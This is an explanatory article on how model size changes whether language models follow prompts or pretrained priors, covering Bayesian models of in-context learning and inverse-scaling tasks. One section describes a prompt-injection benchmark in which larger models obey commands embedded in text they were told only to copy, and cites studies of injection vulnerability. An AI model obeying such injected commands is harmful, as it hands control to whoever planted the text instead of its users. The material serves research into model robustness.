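# Pretrained Priors and In-Context Evidence: How Model Size Changes What Language Models Follow

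## What do "prior" and "evidence" mean for a language model, and what is the puzzle about size?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. When it answers a question, it can draw on what it learned in training and on the prompt, which is the text a user has just supplied. The two usually agree. To find out how much a model relies on each, researchers write prompts that conflict with what it learned. Larger models follow the prompt more than smaller ones in some of these experiments and less in others.

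One such prompt is an instruction to give a quote that ends in "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". A model continues with "heavy" if it follows the instruction and "fonder" if it recites the proverb. Another prompt is a list of film reviews with their labels swapped, so that every favorable review is labeled "negative" and every unfavorable one "positive", followed by a new review for the model to label.

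*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) found that larger models recited the proverb more often than smaller ones. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that large models followed the swapped labels, while small models mostly did not.

### Training, size and prompts

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it (also called weights), so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Pretraining repeats this step over a very large collection of text, typically from the internet. The model gives "fonder" a high probability because the text it trained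 on nearly always continued the proverb that way, not because anyone entered the proverb as a fact.

Size means the number of parameters. Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters and share their training data and procedure, so they differ only in size. Other comparisons are less controlled. Lu and colleagues had to assume the size order of several models they tested because OpenAI had not published the sizes. McKenzie and colleagues order models by training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in pretraining, because it predicts performance better than parameter count does. Their "larger" model is one trained with more compute, whether that went into more parameters or more text. This matters for a question about memory because a model trained on more text was trained on more copies of the proverb, whatever its parameter count.

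After pretraining, the parameters normally stay fixed, so a user influences the model through the prompt. A prompt may contain an instruction, a statement of fact or some worked examples, each pairing an input with its answer. Researchers call a prompt with a few worked examples "few-shot" and one with none "zero-shot". In-context learning is adaptation to a task from the prompt alone, with no change to the parameters. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes this ability as mysterious, because pretraining only trains the model to predict the next token, not to learn from examples. In-context evidence is anything in the prompt that favours one reading of the task, or one answer, over another.

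A base model has had only pretraining. Many models then go through instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei and Zhou, 2023), a blog post on the swapped-label study, gives the example of a question about the sentiment of "This movie is great", with the answer "Positive". This training might make a model better at picking up a task from its prompt, but it might also strengthen the model's association between the word "positive" and praise. So comparing a small base model with a large tuned one cannot isolate the effect of size.

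As models grow, their forecasts of text improve predictably, and their scores on most tasks rise too. In inverse scaling, scores fall as models grow, and in U-shaped scaling they fall and then recover. Because a score depends on what the tester counts as correct, falling accuracy can mean that models follow the prompt either less or more. On the quotation task, the correct answer is the one the prompt asks for, so accuracy falls when models follow the prompt less. Lu and colleagues kept the true labels on the reviews they used for scoring, so a model that learned the swap perfectly would get zero, and falling accuracy there means that models follow the prompt more.

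### Bayes' rule in odds form

Researchers often describe the contest between training and prompt with Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that determines how far evidence should move an opinion. Its handiest form uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. For evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives

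P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

and an equation of the same form for not-H. Dividing the one by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes the likelihood ratio as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data". Very surprising evidence can therefore carry no weight at all, if H and not-H predict it equally badly.

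In *Bayesian Updating*, Orloff and Bloom (2022) give the example of a disease that affects 0.5% of people. A test detects it in 99% of those who have it and gives a false alarm in 2% of those who do not. For a randomly chosen person, the prior odds of disease are 0.005/0.995, or 1 to 199. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of 49.5/199 after a positive result, about 1 to 4, which is a probability of roughly 20%. The person is still probably healthy, even though the test is good evidence, because the prior odds against disease outweigh it.

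Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

On this scale zero means even odds, positive numbers favour H and negative numbers count against it. With natural logarithms the medical example becomes −5.29 + 3.90 = −1.39, so after one positive test the person is still more likely not to have the disease. If a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, also comes back positive, it adds another 3.90. The total rises to 2.51, or odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of disease.

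Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the same equation for a language model. Their hypothesis is a "concept" c that might govern the model's behaviour, such as a particular personality. They write c′ for everything that is not c, and x for the prompt:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

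The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, or b. If c is what the prompt supports (for example, that the labels are swapped or that the quote ends in "heavy"), then a very negative b means that pretraining left the model strongly inclined against c. The last term is the contribution of the in-context evidence. The equation is useful for keeping track of these two contributions even if the model doesn't compute this sum internally.

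### Three things that go by the name of "prior"

The equation does not settle what the hypothesis is about, and different researchers have had different things in mind.

In the Stanford AI Lab's post, the hypothesis is about which task the prompt poses. Pretraining text includes news reports, pages of questions and answers, and reviews with ratings, and a model has to infer the kind of document to predict such text well. The post calls the patterns a model learns this way concepts. A "news topics" concept, for instance, covers the vocabulary and layout of news stories and the relation between a story and its topic. The prior is then over tasks, and the kind of input, the set of possible answers, the formatting, and the pairing of inputs with answers are all evidence about the task.

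Lu and colleagues use the term "semantic priors" for the ordinary meaning of the label words. A model associates "positive" with praise before it sees any examples in the prompt. An experimenter can remove this meaning without changing the reviews by labelling them "foo" and "bar". The model must then work out from the examples which label goes with favourable reviews, though it keeps whatever it learned in pretraining about how such reviews read. Labels that look neutral may still suggest one answer. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, noticed that the label "0" leans towards "negative", so they randomly reassigned the labels for every prompt.

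The proverb is another kind of prior, a memorised sequence. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) studies memorised facts, using prompts that assert, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. A prior like this concerns one particular item, and a given model may not have it. The GPT-2 models tested, and the Pythia models (an open research series) up to 2.8 billion parameters, scored 0% when asked who wrote a book, even when nothing in the prompt contradicted the right answer. When one of these models repeats a false author from its prompt, it is not overriding a memorised answer.

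These meanings of "prior" sometimes overlap. One task in McKenzie and colleagues' collection redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, so the prompt conflicts with both the usual meaning of a symbol and a memorised string of digits. Still, treating the meanings as the same makes compatible findings seem contradictory. The claims that larger models rely more on their priors and that they rely less on them can both be true if one is about proverbs and the other is about the word "positive".

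The swapped-label prompt shows how much the meanings can differ within a single text. Its reviews, label words and layout all suggest that the task is ordinary sentiment classification, and only the pairing of reviews with labels counts against this. A model that then labels a rave review "positive" follows most of the evidence about the task but goes against the evidence about the labels, so saying that it ignores the context is at best half right.

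Early researchers of in-context learning had a similar dispute, over how much models learn from the way a prompt pairs inputs with labels. In experiments described in the Stanford AI Lab's post, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones and found that accuracy barely dropped, which suggested that models learn little from the pairing. Other researchers theorized that a model learns from its examples much as a training algorithm would, in which case the pairing should matter a great deal. Pan and colleagues distinguished task recognition, which is working out which familiar task the prompt poses, from task learning, which is picking up a new pairing of inputs and labels. Random labels are enough for task recognition. In their experiments, task recognition hardly improved with model size, while task learning improved a lot. Both sides had therefore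 described a real ability, and a researcher who tested only small models would have seen mostly task recognition.

The evidence also differs between experiments. The quotation prompt contains one instruction, while Lu and colleagues' prompts contain sixteen examples of each label by default. A single instruction could have little effect on a model's output even if 32 examples would easily change it, and this difference would not require changing any theory of priors.

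### The puzzle

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on the prompt because they draw more strongly on what they learned in pretraining. If so, a larger model should associate "positive" with praise more firmly, and examples with swapped labels should have more trouble overriding that association. Lu and colleagues note the conflict, writing that larger models "presumably have stronger priors", yet the larger models were the ones that overrode them. "Presumably" is appropriate because a stronger prior for label words is inferred from the general superiority of large models, and that inference could be wrong.

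In the log-odds equation, a model follows the prompt when b plus the contribution of the evidence is above zero. If increasing size only made b more negative, larger models would follow the prompt less often on every task, and the swapped-label result could not occur. If it only increased the contribution of the evidence, larger models should have written "heavy" more often, but they wrote it less. Neither change alone can explain both results if it acts in the same direction on every task. So if size strengthens the pretrained prior, why do larger models override it more readily in some experiments?

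The models' choices alone cannot settle this, because a choice shows only whether the sum was above or below zero. A large model that adopts swapped labels may have a weak prior, or it may have a strong prior and get more out of each example. Telling these apart requires measuring the prior by itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) does this by recording the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers before any outside evidence appears, and again after a tool or a user has proposed an answer. The change in log-odds is the evidence's contribution. The paper's "prior" includes anything the model already leans towards, memorised or not, including the wrong totals it tends to produce in arithmetic.

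## How is in-context learning written as Bayesian inference?

A Bayesian account of in-context learning has to connect the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for hypotheses to the probabilities that a language model gives for the next token. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a simplified picture of where text comes from, and many later accounts build on it.

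### Text from a hidden concept

In this picture, every document has a hidden concept, such as "Wikipedia biography", which determines how likely one kind of word is to follow another. Biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation.

A model that has learned to infer the concept of a document can do the same with a prompt. After the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On the Bayesian account, the two finished lines are evidence that the text is about nationalities, and Curie's nationality comes from pretraining. As a formula:

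p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each concept, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. Suppose there are only two concepts, nationalities and occupations, which have probabilities of 90% and 10% given the prompt. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.7 under the first and 0.05 under the second, the model gives it a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.635. Adding more examples to the prompt changes the weights.

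Inference is difficult because a prompt does not look like a document. No biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are unlikely under every concept and add noise. Xie and colleagues worked out when the inference still succeeds despite this noise. If θ* is the concept behind the examples and θ is a rival, then after n examples the likelihood of θ relative to that of θ* is exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, this relative likelihood shrinks exponentially as n grows. With r = −0.5, twenty examples reduce it by a factor of about 22,000.

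Whether r is negative depends on a comparison between signal and noise, which Xie and colleagues call the distinguishability condition:

Σⱼ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up, over the tokens of one example, how much better θ* predicts each token than θ does on average (the KL divergence). The right side bounds the noise from the unnatural start of each example and from the delimiter (the line break or other mark between examples). Longer examples add tokens to the left side without adding noise to the right. If the condition holds for every rival, the model's top answer becomes the one most probable under θ* as the number of examples grows without limit, which gives the lowest possible error rate. Xie and colleagues proved a weaker result for rivals too similar to θ* to satisfy the condition, in which the extra error shrinks as the examples get longer.

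The proof assumes that the documents come from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and emit a token at each one. A concept is a set of probabilities for those moves. The proof also assumes that the model reproduces the pretraining distribution exactly, that delimiters are about equally common under all concepts, and that examples start roughly as text after a delimiter would. The concept θ* must be among those in the pretraining data and make no move between states impossible. Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, point out that the proof also implicitly assumes that similar texts about different people appear next to each other in the pretraining data. Otherwise, a model would never have seen one biography follow another.

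Two of these assumptions limit what the theorem can explain about the effect of model size. The first is that the model fits its training data perfectly. Such a model cannot improve by growing, so size does not appear in the theory. The second is that the number of examples is unlimited, which makes the strength of any nonzero prior irrelevant to the result. The model's predictions eventually follow whichever concept the examples support, as long as its prior is above zero, but a real prompt may end long before that happens.

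### GINC, an artificial test

To test the theory on actual networks, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, GINC, from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. Each hidden state combines an entity (the counterpart of Einstein) with a property (the counterpart of nationality), and a ten-by-ten table gives the token for each combination. The entity usually stays the same from one step to the next while the property keeps changing, as in a biography. The five concepts share the table and differ only in which property tends to follow which. The tokens are meaningless strings of letters. The pretraining text contains 1,000 documents, or about ten million tokens.

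Xie and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3) and LSTMs (an older type), then prompted both with up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens each. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. When they pretrained a transformer on only one of the five concepts, extra examples no longer helped. In-context learning also failed when the pretraining text contained every possible transition but in random order. The networks therefore needed text with several concepts to tell apart, not just varied text.

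Prompts built from concepts outside the original five failed too. That could be a problem for any Bayesian account of swapped labels, because pretraining text presumably contains few reviews that call a good film "negative". If the swapped task had a prior of exactly zero, no number of examples could make it more probable. Yet in an experiment by Frieda Rong, described in the Stanford AI Lab's post, GPT-3 almost perfectly learned a made-up task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a concept may be a combination of parts. A model could then assemble a new task from familiar ones, such as sentiment analysis plus a swap, and the prior for the combination would be low but not zero. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any task can be described as a combination of parts.

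Larger transformers did better on GINC. With 64 examples of ten tokens each and the smallest vocabulary, accuracy was 60% at 29 million parameters, 81% at 85 million and 85% at 115 million. The smallest model had also learned the pretraining text less well, which may explain much of its lower accuracy. The other two had learned it equally well, and Xie and colleagues take the gap between them as a sign that size also helps in some other way. But that gap is within the margin of error, and it disappears with the largest vocabulary. An LSTM with 28 million parameters reached 96%, higher than all three transformers.

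### From the posterior to a learning curve

Comparing models of different sizes requires a formula for a finite number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived one from Bayes' rule. Let there be M possible tasks, T₁ to T_M, with prior probabilities ρ₁ to ρ_M that add up to one. After a prompt D, the posterior probability of task m is

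p(T_m | D) = p(D | T_m) × ρ_m / Σⱼ p(D | Tⱼ) × ρⱼ

Arora and colleagues treat the examples as independent of one another once the task is known and, to keep the algebra simple, as identical. If a single example has probability P_m under task m, then n of them have probability P_m^n, and the posterior becomes

p(T_m | D) = P_m^n × ρ_m / Σⱼ Pⱼ^n × ρⱼ

The probability of the next example is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by this posterior:

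p(next example | D) = Σ_m P_m^(n+1) × ρ_m / Σ_m P_m^n × ρ_m

Of the n + 1 factors in the numerator, n come from the evidence and one from the prediction. In practice, an example consists of several tokens, and some examples are more informative than others. Arora and colleagues allow for this by replacing n with K × n, where K is a fitted number they call the in-context learning (ICL) efficiency coefficient. If K is 0.5, two examples have the effect of one.

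The formula becomes easier to read with only two tasks, the one that the examples demonstrate (marked +) and a rival (marked −). P₊ and P₋ are then the probabilities of an example under each:

p(next example | D) = [P₊^(Kn+1) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn+1) ρ₋] / [P₊^(Kn) ρ₊ + P₋^(Kn) ρ₋]

The two terms in the denominator are the unnormalised posterior weights of the two tasks. Dividing the first by the second gives the posterior odds, and taking logarithms gives

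log posterior odds = log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + K × n × log(P₊/P₋)

This is the odds form of Bayes' rule again, with the prior log-odds b as the first term. The evidence from each example is the efficiency K times the log ratio of P₊ to P₋, which measures how well the model tells the two tasks apart. A model could therefore use evidence better either by learning more efficiently from each example (a higher K) or by telling the two tasks apart more clearly.

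Suppose two models both give swapped labels a prior probability of 1%, so b is −4.6. In the first model, a swapped label has a probability of 0.8 if the task is swapped and 0.2 if it is ordinary, and K is 0.5. In the second model, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, and K is 1. Each example adds 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69 in the first model and 1 × log 2 = 0.69 in the second. Both therefore come to favour the swapped task at the seventh example, even though they differ in K and in how probable a swapped label is under the ordinary task.

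Their answers still differ. The probability of the next example can be rewritten as

p(next example | D) = P₋ + (P₊ − P₋) × σ(log posterior odds)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. This is an S-shaped curve that rises from a floor of P₋ to a ceiling of P₊. With no examples, the first imaginary model gives the swapped label a probability of about 21% and the second about 40%. A researcher who can see both the floor and the ceiling can work out K separately. Often only the ceiling is visible, because a long enough prompt reaches it, whereas the floor has to come from the fit. Arora and colleagues warn that such unobserved values invite overfitting. With M tasks the full formula has M² + M parameters before K is added, and they cut the total to 3M + 1 by giving several of the unobserved probabilities the same value.

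The total effect of the evidence is easier to measure than its parts. Kawada and Kellis do this by comparing log-odds before and after the evidence is given. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this method to forecasts of scientific results. After sixteen pieces of evidence, Qwen3's odds on the true outcome had risen the most, by a factor of about 2.7, and Claude Opus 5's had risen the least, by a factor of about 1.4. The comparison removes the prior, but it does not show whether a model that moved little used the evidence poorly or had good reason to treat it as uninformative.

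### Diminishing returns and the crossover point

In the two-task formula every example adds the same amount to the log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues start from the same idea. They suppose that each label in the prompt that fits concept c counts against its complement c′ by a fixed amount, so N such labels should give evidence proportional to N. Measurements on real models show a slower build-up, and they therefore write

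log posterior odds = b + γN^(1−α)

with γ, the evidence weight, above zero and α between zero and one. (Their full model has a further term for direct changes to the network's activations.) Setting α to zero and γ to K × log(P₊/P₋) turns the right-hand side back into the two-task formula of Arora and colleagues.

The exponent is an empirical correction that Bayes' rule does not by itself require. It comes from earlier findings that, over a long prompt, a model's loss on the nth example (the negative log-probability of the right answer) falls towards a minimum roughly as A/n^α for some constant A. Bigelow and colleagues discount the evidence to match, following a derivation in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025). Adding up A/n^α over the first N examples gives approximately A × N^(1−α)/(1−α), so γ is A/(1−α).

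A Bayesian might still expect something like α. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, interpret it as the diminishing return from correlated observations, since an example that resembles earlier ones adds less information. A small test of GPT-3 by Xie and colleagues fits this reading. On a sentence-completion task, accuracy was 69.8% with five examples, 69.6% with the same five repeated, and 71.4% with ten different ones. The differences are small, but the repeated examples evidently did not count as new evidence, which is a reason not to take the "identical examples" in the derivation by Arora and colleagues too literally.

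A model switches to the context-supported hypothesis when the log-odds reach zero. Setting b + γN^(1−α) = 0 and solving for N gives the crossover point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

This applies when b is negative. If b is positive, the model favours the hypothesis before it has any examples. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the probability of a model giving the answer that fits c equals the probability it assigns to c, which is σ(b + γN^(1−α)). (One of their equations has a minus sign inside σ because it uses the mirror image of the sigmoid defined above.) Strictly, this assumption conflicts with a finite γ, because if c always produced the matching answer and c′ never did, a single example would rule out one of the two hypotheses. Kowalyshyn and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a floor and a ceiling to the curve, as in the rewritten formula above.

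Here is one curve with invented values, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. The crossover point is (6/1.5)² = 16 examples. The last column shows a model with the same prior and crossover point, but evidence that adds up linearly (α = 0, γ = 0.375).

| Examples (N) | Log-odds, α = 0.5 | Probability, α = 0.5 | Probability, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −4.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 4 | −3.0 | 4.7% | 1.1% |
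| 9 | −1.5 | 18% | 6.8% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 82% | 97% |
| 36 | 3.0 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 6.0 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

With α = 0.5, the first example adds 1.5 to the log-odds. Further increases of 1.5 take three more examples, then five, then seven. The first few examples provide substantial evidence but barely change the answer, because the log-odds are still far below zero. The model almost never follows its prompt with four examples and nearly always follows it with 36, so an experiment that stopped at four would miss the change.

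Diminishing returns also make the crossover point more sensitive to the prior. If b doubles to −12, N* rises from 16 to 64, whereas with linear evidence it would rise only to 32. Doubling γ instead of b lowers N* from 16 to 4. Because N* depends only on α and the ratio of b to γ, a researcher needs the rest of the curve to separate the prior from the evidence weight.

A negative b need not come from a memorised fact or the meaning of a word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on random walks between sixteen unrelated words, arranged in either a ring or a four-by-four grid. The model had to predict a neighbour of the current word. They let b fall with the complexity of the arrangement, measured as the number of bits needed to list its connections (64 for the ring and 96 for the grid). The fitted prior was more negative for the grid, although the model can hardly have memorised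 either arrangement.

### What the word "Bayesian" claims

A network can behave as these formulas describe without storing a prior, computing a likelihood and multiplying the two. If text comes from hidden concepts, the posterior-weighted average is the best possible prediction of the next token, so a network that predicts well enough will approximate it, whatever method it learned in training. Wurgaft and colleagues call this kind of explanation rational analysis, a term from cognitive science for explaining behaviour as the best adaptation to a task under given constraints.

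In one experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of balls drawn from a limited set of urns, each with its own mix of ball types. They compared the transformers with two ideal Bayesian predictors, one whose prior covered only the urns in the training data and one whose prior covered every possible urn. Depending on the number of urns and the length of training, a transformer behaved like one predictor, the other or a mixture of both. Wurgaft and colleagues could forecast its predictions almost perfectly without looking at its weights. This supports the Bayesian description of the transformers' behaviour but doesn't establish what procedure they use internally. Arora and colleagues are similarly cautious about large models, and say their results are compatible with the Bayesian interpretation but don't prove it.

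So b and γ are not settings that someone could look up inside a model. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) note that ordinary in-context learning goes directly from examples to a prediction, and that training has already fixed the balance between prior and evidence. To control the prior, they had to train a transformer on prompts that began with extra datasets showing what kinds of task to expect.

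A model may also reach Bayesian-looking answers partly by copying. Transformers contain circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat whatever came next, and on the random walks this alone would often produce a correct neighbour. Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. When they mixed walks from the ring and the grid, the activations represented both arrangements separately, which is hard to explain by copying. They also transplanted activations from a prompt about one arrangement into a prompt about the other. This raised the probability of neighbours from the first arrangement, even for pairs that had never appeared together in the second prompt. For those pairs, however, the effect emerged only in later layers. They conclude that the model both infers the arrangement and copies.

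Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sets of examples for each number of examples, averaged the model's probabilities, and fitted the formula to those averages. A smooth average could come from a model that shifts gradually on every prompt or from one that switches abruptly at a different point on each. If the model switches abruptly, N* would still give roughly the point at which half of the prompts had succeeded, but γ would partly reflect how much the prompts differed from one another, as well as how far each example moved the model.

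## On which tasks did larger models follow the prompt less?

Most of the evidence that larger models follow the prompt less comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie and colleagues organised in 2022. They asked entrants for tasks on which larger language models do worse. Each entry needed at least 300 examples and a plot of results on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. To check that entrants hadn't just picked examples that GPT-3 happened to get wrong, the organisers also ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. The models in the contest, most of them base models, took between 10^18 and 10^23 FLOPs (arithmetic operations) to train.

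Eleven of the contest's 99 submissions won a prize, all of the lowest class, partly because many entries did not convincingly show that the failures would matter in practice. Marking wrong answers as right can produce inverse scaling on an easy task, so the organisers paid people to answer at least 50 random examples from each winning task. Their answers matched the labels on at least 98% of the examples, and on all of them for the four tasks described below.

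Inverse scaling seems to be fairly rare, though a contest that rewards examples of it can't show how common it is. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites a count of 12 out of 204 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found inverse scaling on 7.7% of the problems in standard benchmarks. The paper attributes the failures it found to overthinking by the larger models, not to memorised text, so worse performance in larger models is not by itself evidence that the pretrained prior is responsible.

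McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by the likely cause of the falling scores and attributed four to a "strong prior", their term for larger models' heavier reliance on pretraining. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the contest measured only the scores.

For three of the four tasks, the organisers compared two continuations of the prompt and counted the model as correct if it gave the right one a higher probability, so random guessing scores 50%. The method works even on small models that rarely produce a usable answer, but it leaves out any other continuation the model might have written. A model that gives "heavy" a probability of 3% and "fonder" 1% counts as following the instruction, although it would almost certainly have written something else.

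### Resisting Correction

Resisting Correction has 7,344 examples. Each prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, followed by a few sentences, each with an exact copy. The last sentence contains something odd, such as "prios" where the writer evidently meant "priors". The prompt includes the copy up to that point, and the model must choose between the misspelling and the correct word. Other examples alter a word in a famous quotation or change a singular to a plural.

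Small models usually kept the error, but larger ones corrected it more often, so accuracy generally fell with size. Accuracy showed signs of recovering among the larger models in Google's PaLM, Meta's OPT, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla series, but Chinchilla was the only series in which the largest model did better than the smallest. Accuracy declined more steeply in two series of models further trained to be helpful than in base models.

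The prompt provides weaker evidence for copying than it appears to. The demonstrations in the sample prompt that McKenzie and colleagues print contain no errors, so a model that copies its input and a model that writes the most likely English would produce the same output for all of them. The demonstrations therefore provide almost no evidence for one behavior over the other (their likelihood ratio is close to one). The only remaining evidence is the three-word instruction and the misspelled input.

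### Memo Trap

The prompt about absence, with the options "heavy" and "fonder", comes from Memo Trap, which has 936 examples. In most model series, accuracy fell with every increase in size. OPT and PaLM recovered slightly at their largest sizes, but both series began above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 also scored below chance, and lower than every GPT-3 model. Its score cannot be placed on the same curve because OpenAI has not published its training compute. Still, the score was the clearest sign at the time that the problem might not go away with better models.

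McKenzie and colleagues point out a flaw in the scoring. A model that prefers "fonder" could be starting a longer quote that does end in "heavy", but a test based only on the next word would wrongly count this as a failure. They suggest adding a full stop to both options. The example they print already has the full stops, so the flaw may affect only part of the data. To explain the trend, it would also have to affect larger models more than smaller ones, which is possible, since a larger model is presumably better at planning such a sentence.

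The organisers also tested Anthropic's base models during training, using 15 checkpoints of each up to 400 billion tokens of text. On Memo Trap and Redefine, the small models tended to improve as training went on, while the large ones improved and then got worse. A model's parameter count does not change during training, so the large models' decline must come from further training. The small models did not decline with further training, which suggests that a model needs both enough parameters and enough text before the memorised answer overrides the prompt.

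### Redefine

The 1,244 examples in Redefine give a familiar symbol or word a new meaning. One redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. The results were noisy, but in every series the largest model did worse than the smallest. All the series started above chance, and more than half ended at or below it.

A small model could get the π example right without understanding the redefinition. The digit 4 appears in the prompt and the digit 3 does not, so a tendency to repeat recent text would be enough. Some of the other examples do not involve memorised meanings. In one, the model must treat numbers as text, do no computation, and give the first digit of "998+109", which is 9. A model that can add may compute 1,107 and answer 1, an error that a model too weak to do the addition is less likely to make. Part of the decline on Redefine may therefore come from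 better arithmetic, although McKenzie and colleagues do not break the results down this way.

A similar test in computer code leaves less room for such shortcuts. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Python programs whose first line swaps the names of two standard functions, "len" (which measures length) and "print". After the swap, the program has to call them in the reverse of the usual order to print the length of something. The models preferred the usual order, which was now wrong, and larger models were less accurate. Python's rules define exactly what the swap means, so ambiguity in the instruction cannot explain the larger models' errors.

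### Prompt Injection

The fourth task has 1,000 examples. The prompt instructs the model to repeat or capitalise a series of sentences and not to obey any commands in them. Several ordinary sentences are followed by a command, which the model should also repeat or capitalise. This task has no second option to compare, and the score is the model's loss on the correct continuation, which is lower when the model gives that continuation a higher probability.

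The loss fell until models reached about 10^21 training FLOPs, then rose in every series. McKenzie and colleagues' explanation is that the smallest models cannot do the copying task, medium-sized models learn it from the examples, and larger ones start to follow the embedded command. The rise in loss does not measure how often a model changed its answer, because loss also rises when a model that was already wrong becomes more confident.

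This task differs from the other three because the text that misleads the model is in the prompt. In Memo Trap, a large model fails by reciting something from pretraining that the prompt told it not to recite. This task has no proverb to recite or usual meaning to fall back on, and a larger model fails by following the newest part of the prompt over an earlier part. McKenzie and colleagues describe the result as a tendency to follow the most recent command. One could still call this tendency a prior, since training leaves a model inclined to act on the last request it read, but it is an inclination to follow prompts. The drop in performance is therefore not evidence that larger models rely less on what their prompts contain.

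The trend is also less regular than the contest suggested. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger models in two open families were generally more likely to follow injected text, though the pattern was erratic in one family. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested several sizes of another open model and found that the tendency to follow injected text rose and then fell with size.

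### What happened with a larger model and one more example

Soon after the contest, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on all eleven winning tasks. The largest took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then recovered on six tasks and rose throughout on one. The paper still classed the other four as inverse scaling. Among the strong-prior tasks, accuracy eventually rose on Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, but not on Redefine or Prompt Injection.

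Wei and colleagues then put one solved example from the same task before each prompt. The table gives the results with and without the example, measured as percent accuracy for the first three tasks and as loss for Prompt Injection, where lower is better.

| Task | Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | original | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| | one example added | 95.2 | 90.9 | 96.6 | 98.4 |
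| Memo Trap | original | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| | one example added | 55.9 | 38.3 | 44.1 | 57.8 |
| Redefine | original | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| | one example added | 64.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 | 69.1 |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | original | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| | one example added | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The first point on each of these curves comes from the 1B model, which is not comparable with the other three because Google trained it on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion. The drop from 1B to 8B therefore reflects almost twenty times as much training text as well as more parameters. Without the 1B model, accuracy on the original prompts rises with size on Resisting Correction. On Memo Trap it dips by 2.5 points and then climbs by 9. Only Redefine shows a steady decline, of about 21 points. Among PaLM models that differ in size alone, only one of the three tasks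 clearly supports the claim that larger models follow the prompt less.

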